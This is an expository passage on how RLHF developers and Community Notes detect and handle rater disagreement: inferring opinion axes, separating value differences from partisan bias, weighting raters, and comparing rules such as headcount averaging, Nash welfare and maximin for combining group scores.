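Training fits the functions and all the raters' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula on comparisons that carry rater IDs. Adding a rater later requires only a new weight vector, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one. Freedman allows negative weights, so opposing raters can share one function. LoRe, an earlier version of the method, doesn't allow them, so it would need a separate function for favouring Y.

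To find groups, a developer can cluster the weights or check whether they follow raters' declared positions, but still has to interpret the functions, which needn't correspond to recognisable values. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar model and suggests clustering raters when there is too little data to fit a model for each person. Its mathematical guarantees for the individual models assume that raters vary along every dimension the model has to learn. If nobody from a group takes part, the model may never learn what distinguishes that group.

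### How many groups or axes

An extra cluster or axis almost always improves the fit to the training ratings, as the three clusters in the small table showed. A better test is to hide some ratings, fit models with different numbers of axes to the rest, and compare their errors on the hidden ratings. The developer hides individual ratings, not whole raters or items, so that the model still has data about every rater and item. An extra axis is worth keeping if it clearly reduces the error on several random splits. The same test works for clusters of reward models, which can be compared by the probability they assign to the hidden choices.

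An axis's share of the variation is a poor guide to whether it reflects a real pattern in the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos randomly shuffled the values of Community Notes ratings and fitted a model with two axes. Each axis accounted for half of the variation that the two captured, but together they did not improve predictions of ratings hidden from the model.

There may also be no clear groups to find. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who study language technology, the main axis explained only 11.7% of the variation in responses, so a few opposing camps would have described the respondents poorly. Polis would still divide such respondents into groups, because it considers only two to five groups when choosing the number.

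Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a count. Gelauff then recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the same number as Polis in 70, a higher number in 33 and a lower number in 9. The counts differ because Polis regroups participants as votes arrive and starts each calculation from the previous result, so the order of events affects the outcome. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better, but recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed.

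Hiding a whole topic is a stricter test. If a rater's position, learned from the other topics, predicts how that person rates the hidden one, the axis probably reflects a general viewpoint. Otherwise, it may only describe the subjects in the training data.

### A second axis in Community Notes

X's model places raters on a single axis. To test whether one axis is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two factors for each rater and note, using 212.9 million public ratings from June 2026 by 1.07 million raters on 2.33 million notes. Rotating the two axes doesn't change the predictions, so the researchers chose the rotation in which the first axis captured as much of the disagreement as possible.

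The table shows the typical error in predicting hidden ratings, measured on the 0-to-1 scale. The general test used a smaller set of 55.7 million ratings from July because X had replaced the June data by then.

| Axes | All topics | COVID and vaccines | Ukraine and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.335 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.289 | not tested | not tested |

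In the general test, the second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and a third reduced it almost no further. The researchers had already compared one and two axes on the June data and found a similar result.

The topic tests used fixed rater positions learned from eight other topics. Half of the ratings on each hidden topic were used to place its notes, and the other half to test the predictions. On both topics, the second axis reduced the error more than the first. The improvement disappeared when raters' positions on the second axis were shuffled, so it depended on which rater had which position.

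Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, while notes about immigration divide raters strongly on the first but lie near zero on the second. But the researchers did not measure raters' trust directly. The second dimension in the topic tests correlated only weakly with the full model's second axis (0.26), and about as strongly with its first. The tests are good evidence that a second kind of viewpoint exists, but not that it is trust in institutions. Differences in leniency, region or language may explain part of it.

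Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions on the left–right axis form two peaks, while positions on the second axis are spread continuously. These raters can reasonably be described as two political groups, but dividing them into trusting and distrusting groups would require an arbitrary cut-off.

A note's distance from zero on the second axis is closely related to whether X publishes it. The researchers took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the fifth that divided raters least along political lines, and split these into five equal groups by that distance. X had published 71.5% of the group nearest to zero and 11.7% of the group furthest away. Without the 100-rating minimum, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%, partly because notes far from zero attract fewer ratings.

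X may still be right to withhold the notes despite this gap. The notes have low item intercepts whether the model has one axis or two, so some of them may simply be less helpful, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge. Under X's current rule, a two-axis model wouldn't publish them either. But a one-axis model can't show that raters at one end of the second axis find these notes helpful. The researchers leave open whether a publication rule should use that information.

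Developers who train reward models could miss a division in the same way. If half of each party trusts health agencies, an answer that relies on those agencies might get 50% approval from both parties. A comparison by party would make the answer look mediocre and hide the split within each party.

The inferred axes also depend on who supplies the ratings. The most active 10% of raters gave 61.5% of the ratings, so the axes mainly describe disagreement among heavy users. Small language communities have too few raters. For example, notes in Greek script received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek publication rate to 11.68%, so the shortage of ratings accounts for the lower rate.

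### Checking the axis against outside measures

Working out what an axis means requires information from outside the ratings, even if the axis predicts ratings well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) provided such information for X's single axis in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They refitted the model to about 133 million ratings and estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed. They used an expert survey of parties to place these accounts on a left–right scale and on a scale of hostility to elites and institutions.

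The researchers didn't know the raters' politics, so they tested whether the axis was political by using the politics of the people whose posts the notes corrected. If it was, notes on left-wing and right-wing posts should fall on opposite sides. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

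Across 13 countries, an author's position on the country's main political divide predicted which side a note fell on. The average score was 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and scores ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. This is strong evidence that the axis is political, though it doesn't show that a single axis captures all the disagreement.

The main divide can differ between countries and isn't always between left and right. In Japan and Brazil, X's axis also followed attitudes to elites and institutions, which fits the idea that one axis can combine two kinds of disagreement. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), a study of political interactions on Twitter in nine countries, found a left–right divide in eight of them, while the main divide in Germany was between establishment and populist parties. A developer who collects ratings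 in several countries should therefore check what an inferred axis means in each one.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that notes on highly political subjects are less likely to appear. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes qualified for publication, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. There was also a gap around elections in the UK, France and Germany, though it was smaller. Of notes about scams and impersonation, 39% qualified. These figures show how much harder it is to reach agreement across the inferred axis on subjects that divide people along it, but they don't compare the accuracy of the notes.

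Raters' inferred positions can also change when the rating rules change. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after Community Notes replaced majority voting with a rule that rewards agreement across viewpoints. The estimated positions of both notes and contributors became less polarised. Contributors may have changed how they wrote and rated without changing their politics, and other changes on the platform could also explain some of the shift. Either way, a developer who changes the rating task or the way raters earn rewards should infer the groups again from new ratings.

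## Telling value differences from partisan bias

After finding two opposing groups, a developer still has to work out why they disagree. In the invented example, group X gives the X-sided answer 0.9 and group Y gives it 0.1. They could disagree because they want different things, because they believe different statistics, or because each is simply supporting its own side. The ratings look the same in all three cases, but the developer has reason to handle each case differently in training.

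### Four sources of a gap

Two raters may agree that raising the minimum wage would increase pay for most low-paid workers and put a few out of work, yet disagree about whether the higher pay justifies the job losses. This is a difference in values, so no study of employment would settle it. A developer who wants the language model to serve both raters should represent both views in training.

Two raters may care equally about pay and jobs but expect different job losses from the same policy, one 1% and the other 15%. Their disagreement is factual, so the developer should check both estimates against evidence before treating the ratings as preferences. Otherwise, an accurate answer could lose points for contradicting a group's mistaken belief.

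Some raters would reject a proposal from the opposing party but accept the same proposal from their own. The part of a rating that reflects this bias depends on who stands to gain rather than on what the answer contains, which is a reason to discount it.

A rater may also have no settled preference and choose only because the task requires it. That choice contains no information about what the rater wants, so the developer can ask again with a better question or leave the comparison out of the training data.

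| Source of the gap | What would change the rating | Response in training |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | A different trade-off in the answer | Represent both views |
| Different factual beliefs | Convincing evidence | Check the claim |
| Favouring one's own side | A different speaker or beneficiary | Discount the effect |
| No settled preference | Time, wording or order | Measure again |

One rating can have several sources. For example, a party loyalist may adopt a job-loss figure that suits the party, come to believe it, and sincerely judge answers by it.

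### What the raters are there to do

Whether a developer may set a rating aside depends on why the rating counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule any rating they think is wrong. They would recruit raters likely to reproduce their decisions and test those raters on examples the designers had labelled themselves.

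When ratings are treated as evidence, they give the designers a reason to believe something. Raters judging whether a claim is true need relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign. If the designers want to know what the public finds offensive, the raters need to resemble the public, and agreement is no test of quality because a divided public should produce divided ratings. Coyne therefore favours training on the percentage of raters who object, rather than on a majority label, when the aim is to estimate community standards.

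If raters have authority, they act like a small legislature, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken. A single crowdworker lacks this authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to accept their decisions.

How developers should treat partisan bias depends on which of these roles the raters have. Developers who use raters to extend their own judgment can discount it freely. Those who want evidence about facts should discount it too, because loyalty to a party has no bearing on whether a claim is true. But developers who want to predict how the public will receive an answer need the partisan reaction, because it is part of what they are measuring. Discounting is hardest to justify when raters have the authority to decide. Election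 officials count a ballot whatever the voter's motive, and a developer who has promised to follow a panel's decision can't fairly discard votes afterwards for being partisan.

The same goes for majority rule. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept defeat in one vote if they have a chance of winning others. Group Y, with 20 of the 100 raters, would lose every vote on which the groups oppose each other, so its members have less reason to accept the result of a simple majority vote.

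The wording of a task can suit one role and undermine another. Raters may imitate the designers if asked which answer best fits company policy, but make the decision themselves if asked whether the system should be able to produce an answer. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For the minimum-wage answer, economists could check the job-loss figure, a representative panel could judge how the answer treats each side, and length and format could follow the designers' policy.

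### What forced choices leave out

A developer has to establish that raters have a preference before deciding how to treat it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two answers can't establish this, however many the developer collects.

Their model gives each rater a leaning m on a given comparison, which is the chance that the rater prefers answer A minus the chance that the rater prefers B. It runs from −1 to 1. Three quantities then describe the whole pool:

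- μ is the average leaning.
- τ is the variance of the leaning between raters, and measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the average chance that a rater has no preference, which includes ties, refusals and answers that the rater considers impossible to compare.

The model assumes that a rater who has no preference but must choose tosses a fair coin. The chance that a random rater picks A is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so we can estimate only μ from the choices. Any values of α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² are compatible with the same data.

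In the invented example, 80% of raters choose the X-sided answer over the balanced one, so μ is 0.6. Up to 40% of the pool could have no preference, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64. Three very different pools would produce the same 80% vote.

| Pool of 100 raters | Two raters choose differently | One rater chooses differently on a repeat | "No preference" when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 firmly prefer the X-sided answer and 20 the balanced one | 32% | 0% | 0% |
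| Each picks the X-sided answer 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 60 firmly prefer the X-sided answer and 40 have no preference | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Researchers can measure τ by having the same raters repeat a comparison. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ/2 equals the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. For the firm 80-to-20 split, these rates are 0.32 and 0, so τ is 0.64. For the pool in which everyone wavers, both rates are 0.32, so τ is zero.

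The developer can't estimate α from repeated ratings alone. If the forty raters without a preference were replaced by forty who always have one but change it at random, the repeat rate would still be 20%. A "no preference" option distinguishes these two pools, but it can't distinguish the firm split from the pool of waverers. The developer therefore needs both repeated ratings and a "no preference" option to recover all three quantities.

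Saravanan and colleagues turn the result into a rule for developers. If α is high, the developer should ask for more information or abstain. If α is low and τ is high, the developer should personalise. If both are low, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out. In simulations, the rule reliably picked the right action only when it had both repeat ratings and abstentions. The researchers built the simulated data from the same assumptions as their proofs, so the simulations don't show how well the rule works with human raters.

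Real raters may break those assumptions. If they remember their earlier choice and repeat it, their preferences will look more settled than they are. If they use "no preference" to avoid an awkward political judgment, the estimate of α will be too high. The formula also requires large samples, about 15,300 repeat pairs and 61,300 ordinary choices, to be 95% sure of the right action on one comparison when τ and α each lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. These are worst-case bounds and smaller samples will often be enough, but a developer would normally have to pool similar comparisons.

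### Inconsistent raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers neglect this step. It draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Some had apparently never held an opinion and answered only to be cooperative.

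Ghafouri and colleagues separate these non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. A rater who has never considered how a chatbot should discuss abortion may weigh real considerations, but the choice can depend on which one comes to mind first. A rater who chooses A over B in 75% of settings shows a weak preference that is still worth using, while a non-attitude provides no preference to use. The researchers suggest testing for both by repeating items in later sessions, rewording them without changing their meaning and reversing the order of the answers.

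Researchers applied consistency checks to PRISM and to PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would mostly have cancelled out in the averages, so the removed ratings differed systematically from the rest. But this doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. If one social group contains more of the inconsistent raters, removing them also changes whose views the dataset represents.

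Consistency checks don't detect when raters understand a question differently. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a stable difference in values. The remedy is to rewrite the question or interview raters about what they took it to mean.

Ratings can also change between sessions because of working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could alter what raters reward. Colleagues on the same shift might change in the same direction, and averaging their ratings then wouldn't remove the error. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results. Even so, it makes sense to collect the original and repeat ratings under similar conditions.

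Consistency tests cannot distinguish values from partisan bias, because a rater who always backs the same party is as consistent as one with a considered moral position. Saravanan and colleagues state that they do not treat all persistent disagreement as legitimate pluralism.

### Mirrored answers and swapped labels

To test for favouritism, a developer can write pairs of answers that differ only in the side they concern. One answer might argue that a mayor from one party should resign for hiring a relative, and the other would make the same case against a mayor from the opposing party. Raters who apply one standard should approve of both answers equally.

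Mirroring works better for conduct than for policy. Even with no party loyalty, a rater who supports higher taxes on principle will judge an argument for raising them differently from an argument for cutting them. Mirrored cases may also differ in their facts. If one mayor hired a qualified relative through an open competition and the other didn't, raters who know this have a good reason to treat the cases differently.

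Changing only the named source of a text avoids these problems because the wording of the argument stays the same. Chatbot answers often quote politicians, newspapers or research institutes, so the developer can change the attribution and show each version to a random half of the raters.

Suppose raters give an average of 0.8 to content from their own side and 0.4 to content from the other. The developer then takes a single text and attributes it to one side or the other at random. Raters give it 0.65 when the label names their own side and 0.50 when it names the opposing side. This difference of 0.15 is the effect of the label. The remaining 0.25 of the original 0.4 gap may reflect values or factual beliefs, but it may also include favouritism that the content itself triggers, for example through a familiar party slogan.

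Even this subtraction assumes that the label matters as much for ordinary content as for the test text. A label may influence ratings of an ambiguous text more than ratings of one with an obvious slant, so the developer should test several texts. It also helps to test a version with no label. If that version gets 0.60, the own-side label adds 0.05 and the opposing label subtracts 0.10, which suggests that raters mainly punish the other side.

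The test needs more raters than the hypothetical pool contains. If each rater accepts or rejects the text, about 167 people must see each version to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 65% and 50%. Group Y has only 20 members, so each would have to judge about 17 texts to detect an effect of that size in Y alone. Measuring the groups separately is useful because an average label effect of 0.15 across the pool could come from an effect of 0.10 in group X and 0.35 in group Y.

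A label effect can arise without bias, because the source of a claim can be legitimate evidence of its reliability. Suppose a rater's approval of a text equals the rater's estimate of the chance that it is accurate. If the rater believes that one newspaper is right about such claims 65% of the time and another 50% of the time, the ratings will be 0.65 and 0.50, as in the invented case. The rater may be mistaken about the newspapers, but that would be a factual error rather than favouritism.

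Giving raters direct evidence about the claim helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a rater thinks the claim is 65% likely to be true under one source label and 50% likely under the other, and then sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Those beliefs should rise to about 94% and 90%, shrinking the label effect from 0.15 to 0.04. If the effect stays near 0.15, trust in the source is a poor explanation.

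### Partisan rating on Community Notes

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied partisan rating on Birdwatch, as Community Notes was first called, in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Users tended to write notes on posts from political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. This behaviour alone doesn't make their judgments wrong. MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that users had flagged as misleading. For 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed with the users.

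The sample is small, and agreement from one fact-checker is a lenient standard. Still, the result shows how a partisan motive can lead to accurate work. If each side looks only for the other's errors, together they find errors on both sides. A developer who discarded every rating with a partisan motive would lose these corrections.

Researchers can also study partisan reactions by tracking how a single note's ratings change. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed after raters found them helpful. X rescores notes as new ratings arrive, and 13,202 of them (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential users.

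The researchers compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's author to see what happened after a note was displayed. Ratings rose sharply once a note became visible. Raters with views similar to the author's became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more negative. Counterfactual analyses suggest that opponents' negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances.

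Displaying a note doesn't change its text, so the text alone can't explain the shift. However, this is a weaker test than a random label swap, because display also changes who sees the note. The new raters may include more of the post author's supporters, some of whom may have found real faults that earlier raters missed. Organised groups may also have targeted the note. The study shows that visibility divides raters, but not how much of that division is favouritism.

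### Paying for correct answers

For factual questions, researchers can pay a randomly chosen group of respondents for each correct answer and compare them with an unpaid group. Suppose 70% of one party and 30% of the other say unemployment has fallen when they are unpaid, and 60% and 40% say so when they are paid. Payment has halved the gap from 40 points to 20. The usual interpretation is that some unpaid respondents gave their party's answer without believing it, which political scientists call expressive responding, or cheerleading.

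Researchers disagree about how common insincere answers are. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of the research, concludes that differences between the parties' answers often don't come from sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is hard to establish. Respondents may be answering insincerely, or they may be working out an answer that suits their party when they don't know the correct one (congenial inference). Paying respondents could narrow the gap in the second case too, by encouraging them to think harder or admit that they don't know.

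The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles, covering 242 survey questions. He estimated that insincere partisan answers, or "cheerleading", account for about a quarter of survey bias (Poliscidata, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*). On that estimate, a developer who dismissed all partisan disagreement about facts as insincere would be wrong about most of it.

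Some individual studies find even less expressive responding. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) ran several experiments designed to reduce it. For one topic, he asked Republicans whether Barack Obama is a Muslim. He concluded that expressive responding was limited and that people who endorsed such rumours mostly believed them. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) re-examines the evidence for the more comforting view that partisans know the truth but decline to report it.

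In payment experiments, a paid group may appear less partisan only because its members looked up known answers. Respondents may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, whatever they privately think. Graham avoided the first problem by asking about economic outcomes that nobody could yet know. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that payment in that experiment produced no evidence of expressive responding.

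A developer could use the same method by paying raters to identify false claims in an answer before asking whether they approve of it. If groups then agree about the claims but still differ in their approval, factual beliefs can't explain the difference. The method doesn't extend to values, because value questions have no correct answer to pay for.

### Reward models trained on true statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that a reward model trained on facts may have a political slant of its own, which is a risk in using one to check the claims.

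The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, with the two statements in each pair as similar in style and length as possible. They first scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements, and the gap was larger for the larger models.

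They then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, and four datasets covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model gave left-leaning statements higher average scores. The lean again usually grew with model size.

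The team removed political content, a possible cause of the lean, from the data before training. They had found it in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They also considered style, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negations, for example. A simple model given only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets, so the cause is still unknown.

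The truth-trained models favoured the left-leaning side most strongly on labour unions, but favoured the right-leaning side on taxes and the death penalty. This may be because the underlying language models learned political associations from their original training text, and training on facts drew on those associations.

Unequal scores for the two sides can be correct, since statements on a topic like climate change can contain factual claims on which one side is closer to the evidence. But science quizzes can't settle whether to keep the death penalty, so a score gap on that question can't measure truth. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, and it may also have made one side's more persuasive. Developers should therefore use a truth-trained model only on specific, checkable claims, and compare its scores with evidence before letting them override a group's ratings.

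### Weighting raters by agreement

Many methods try to improve the ratings by giving reliable raters more weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed what is now the standard approach, which estimates the true answer and each rater's accuracy together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model training in a method called RGPO.

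RGPO assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. It estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each label when the true preference is A, B or a tie. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring the true preferences and updating the matrices. A rater's reliability is the average of the matrix entries for correct labels.

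Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement with one another works well when they differ in care or knowledge, but it can silence a minority when they differ in values. Suppose 80 raters in group X and 20 in group Y all judge a large set of comparisons without ties. Half the comparisons are ordinary, and raters in both groups choose the better-written answer 90% of the time. The other half are political, and each rater chooses their own side's answer 90% of the time. Because X is larger, the algorithm treats the answer most X raters choose as correct, and it estimates X raters' accuracy at 90%. Y raters match those answers on 90% of the ordinary comparisons but only 10% of the political ones, so it estimates their accuracy at 50%.

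A rater with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so the algorithm gives Y raters' votes no weight when inferring the truth, even on the ordinary comparisons, where they are as accurate as X raters. If the dataset were entirely political, Y raters' accuracy would be 10%, and each of their votes for the Y-sided answer would count as evidence for the X-sided one.

RGPO also trains more strongly on comparisons where reliable raters agree. It scores agreement from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. With equal weights, an 80-to-20 vote scores 0.28. With reliabilities of 0.9 for X and 0.5 for Y, X's weighted share rises to 88% and the score to 0.47, so the method treats a contested comparison as more settled because it has discounted the minority.

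Huang and colleagues call the hidden preference a statistical device that needn't be the one objectively correct answer, but the calculation has the same effect whatever the preference is called. They also report better results than widely used methods on alignment benchmarks, though their method would score well on a benchmark that reflects majority judgments. In Coyne's terms, the method suits raters who extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence about facts, but not raters who represent a divided public.

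### Weighting raters by consistency

Rewarding agreement can also change how people rate. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a rule that Community Notes introduced in September 2022. Contributors gained points when their ratings matched a note's eventual status and lost points when they didn't, and new contributors needed enough points before they could write notes.

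After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the inferred axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and their political match with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts. The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, in which minority raters began to predict the outcome instead of reporting their own view.

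A defender of the rule could argue that the link between politics and ratings weakened because raters became fairer. Raters drifted towards the majority, rather than towards the centre from both sides, which supports conformity as the explanation. But the comparison has no group of raters unaffected by the rule, and Elon Musk's purchase of the platform in October 2022 may have changed who took part and how.

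As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues weight raters by consistency. They predict each rating with the Community Notes model, which accounts for the rater's viewpoint, and measure the error between the predicted and actual ratings. Each rater's weight is one divided by the variance of their errors, so a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one at 0.3.

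This method does not reduce a rater's weight for disagreeing with the majority, as long as the disagreement is predictable. A Y rater who regularly approves of Y-sided notes and rejects X-sided ones has small errors and keeps full weight. In the Community Notes data, the method also predicted unseen ratings better than the platform's own algorithm.

However, a predictable rater can still have poor judgment. A rater who follows the party line on every note has very small prediction errors and gets a high weight. Another who sometimes accepts a good note from the opposing side is harder to predict and may get a lower one. Weighting by consistency protects a minority from the majority, but it does not discount favouritism and may reward it. A developer who wants to protect minorities and discount favouritism needs separate measures, with repeat ratings to find careless raters and swapped labels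 to estimate partisan bias.

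## Choosing a rule for combining the groups' scores

A developer who knows how much each group approves of each answer can choose a rule for combining the groups' scores instead of relying on the pooled reward model's formula. The choice of rule can change which answer wins. The four main options all start from one score per group, whereas the Community Notes algorithm fits its item intercept to individual ratings.

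### Four rules on the same answers

Let a_X and a_Y be the approval that groups X and Y give an answer, and let w_X and w_Y be the groups' shares of the raters, here 0.8 and 0.2.

- The headcount-weighted mean is w_X·a_X + w_Y·a_Y. It equals the average approval of all hundred raters.
- The equal-weight mean is (a_X + a_Y) / 2. Each group counts the same, as each state does in the US Senate.
- The weighted geometric mean is a_X^(w_X) × a_Y^(w_Y). Economists call this kind of product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Halving a group's approval lowers the score by the same proportion whether approval falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1, so a loss hurts most where approval is already low.
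- The maximin rule scores an answer by the smaller of a_X and a_Y, then picks the answer with the highest score.

| Rule | X-sided | Balanced | Y-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount-weighted mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Equal-weight mean | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Maximin | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Only headcount weighting picks the X-sided answer, and only by a small margin. If X's share of the raters fell below 75%, the balanced answer would win under that rule too. The pooled reward model favours the majority much more, ranking the X-sided answer first whenever X has more than half the raters. Under the weighted geometric mean, X needs about 89% of the raters for the X-sided answer to win. Under the other two rules, the balanced answer wins at any split.

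The equal-weight mean depends on how many groups the developer recognises. If a clustering algorithm divided X into four subgroups with identical views, the mean for the X-sided answer would rise to 0.74 and that answer would win again. Such a split doesn't affect the other three rules.

### What maximin can cost

Maximin protects a group that would lose every majority vote. It also doesn't depend on group size, so underrepresenting one side among the raters doesn't bias the result, provided there are enough raters from that side to measure its approval.

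Maximin can sacrifice a lot of approval in one group for a small gain in another. Suppose one answer gets 0.95 from X and 0.55 from Y, and another gets 0.58 and 0.57. Maximin selects the second because its lowest score is 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the first. This lowers approval by 0.37 among the eighty X raters and raises it by 0.02 among the twenty Y raters. The other three rules select the first answer.

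That gain of 0.02 may not be real. If raters either accept or reject each answer, Y's approval has a standard error of about 0.11 with twenty raters, so chance could easily reverse the order. More groups make the problem worse, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. If an answer's true approval were 0.7 in each of ten groups, and twenty raters from each group scored it, the lowest measured approval would average about 0.54.

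Maximin also lets a tiny group veto an answer. Suppose the developer's algorithm finds a third cluster of three raters who dislike long answers. They give the balanced answer 0.05 and each one-sided answer 0.2. The balanced answer's maximin score falls to 0.05, which puts it last, behind the two one-sided answers at 0.10 each. The cluster reflects a taste for brevity rather than a social division, but maximin counts it like any other group. Under headcount weighting, those three raters would lower the balanced answer's score only from 0.70 to 0.68.

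A developer can require a minimum group size or pull small groups' estimates towards the overall average. Both steps reduce the damage from spurious clusters, but they also weaken the protection for small groups that really exist.

### Scores on different scales

All these rules assume that a given score means roughly the same in each group. Suppose the developer adds an answer that leans slightly towards Y, with approval of 0.6 from X and 0.8 from Y. Under maximin the balanced answer still wins, by 0.7 to 0.6. Now suppose Y's raters are harsher and halve all their scores. Y's approval falls to 0.35 for the balanced answer and 0.40 for the Y-leaning one. Each is now the lower of that answer's two scores, so the Y-leaning answer wins.

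If group Y's harshness halves its ratings, it also halves the differences between them, so Y has less influence on the two arithmetic means. The weighted geometric mean still ranks the answers in the same order, because every answer's score shrinks by the same factor.

The geometric mean depends instead on where zero is set. Nash's original bargaining solution multiplies gains over a baseline, and Park and colleagues mention a version that first subtracts each person's lowest reward. In the running example, each group then gains zero from its least favourite answer. This makes the product zero for both one-sided answers, so even a group with 1% of the raters could block the answer it likes least.

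Separately trained reward models have no shared zero at all. Adding 5 to every score from one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but could change the minimum across groups. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, observe that if one model scores every answer lower than the others do, a maximin policy will depend largely on that model. They replace each score r with

r − β · log(average of e^(r/β)),

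where the average is over answers from the starting model and β is the penalty weight used in policy training.

Suppose X's model scores the X-sided, balanced and Y-sided answers 2, 0 and −2, and Y's model scores them −7, −5 and −3. Y's model gives every answer the lower score, so maximin picks the Y-sided answer. If β is 1 and the three answers are equally likely, the adjusted scores are about 0.96, −1.04 and −3.04 for X, and the same scores in reverse order for Y. Maximin now picks the balanced answer because it has the highest minimum score.

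This adjustment removes a constant shift but not a difference in spread. If one group's members choose more consistently, their model produces larger score gaps, which remain after the adjustment. A developer could rescale each group's scores to the same spread, but that would hide when one group cares more about the choice. If all groups also rate a few reference answers that shouldn't divide them, the developer can better distinguish harsh rating from real dissatisfaction.

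### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues apply maximin to language-model training. They first prove that a single reward model must misrepresent at least one group if groups' preferences differ. Under their assumptions, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those of the best model for group u is at least

ε · (1 − group u's share) / (4D).

Here D is a limit on the size of the features that describe answers, and ε measures how distinctive group u is. ε is the difference between u's distance from a chosen comparison group and the largest distance of any other group from that comparison group, where distances are between the groups' preference probabilities. For two completely opposed groups, ε is 1, so at 80 to 20 the minimum error is four times as large for Y as for X.

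A second theorem uses this error to bound the group's loss relative to a language model trained only on its own preferences. The proof squares the parameter distance, but the printed formula leaves the (1 − share) and ε terms unsquared, so the stated bound is stronger than the proof supports. The main conclusion still holds because the corrected bound also grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

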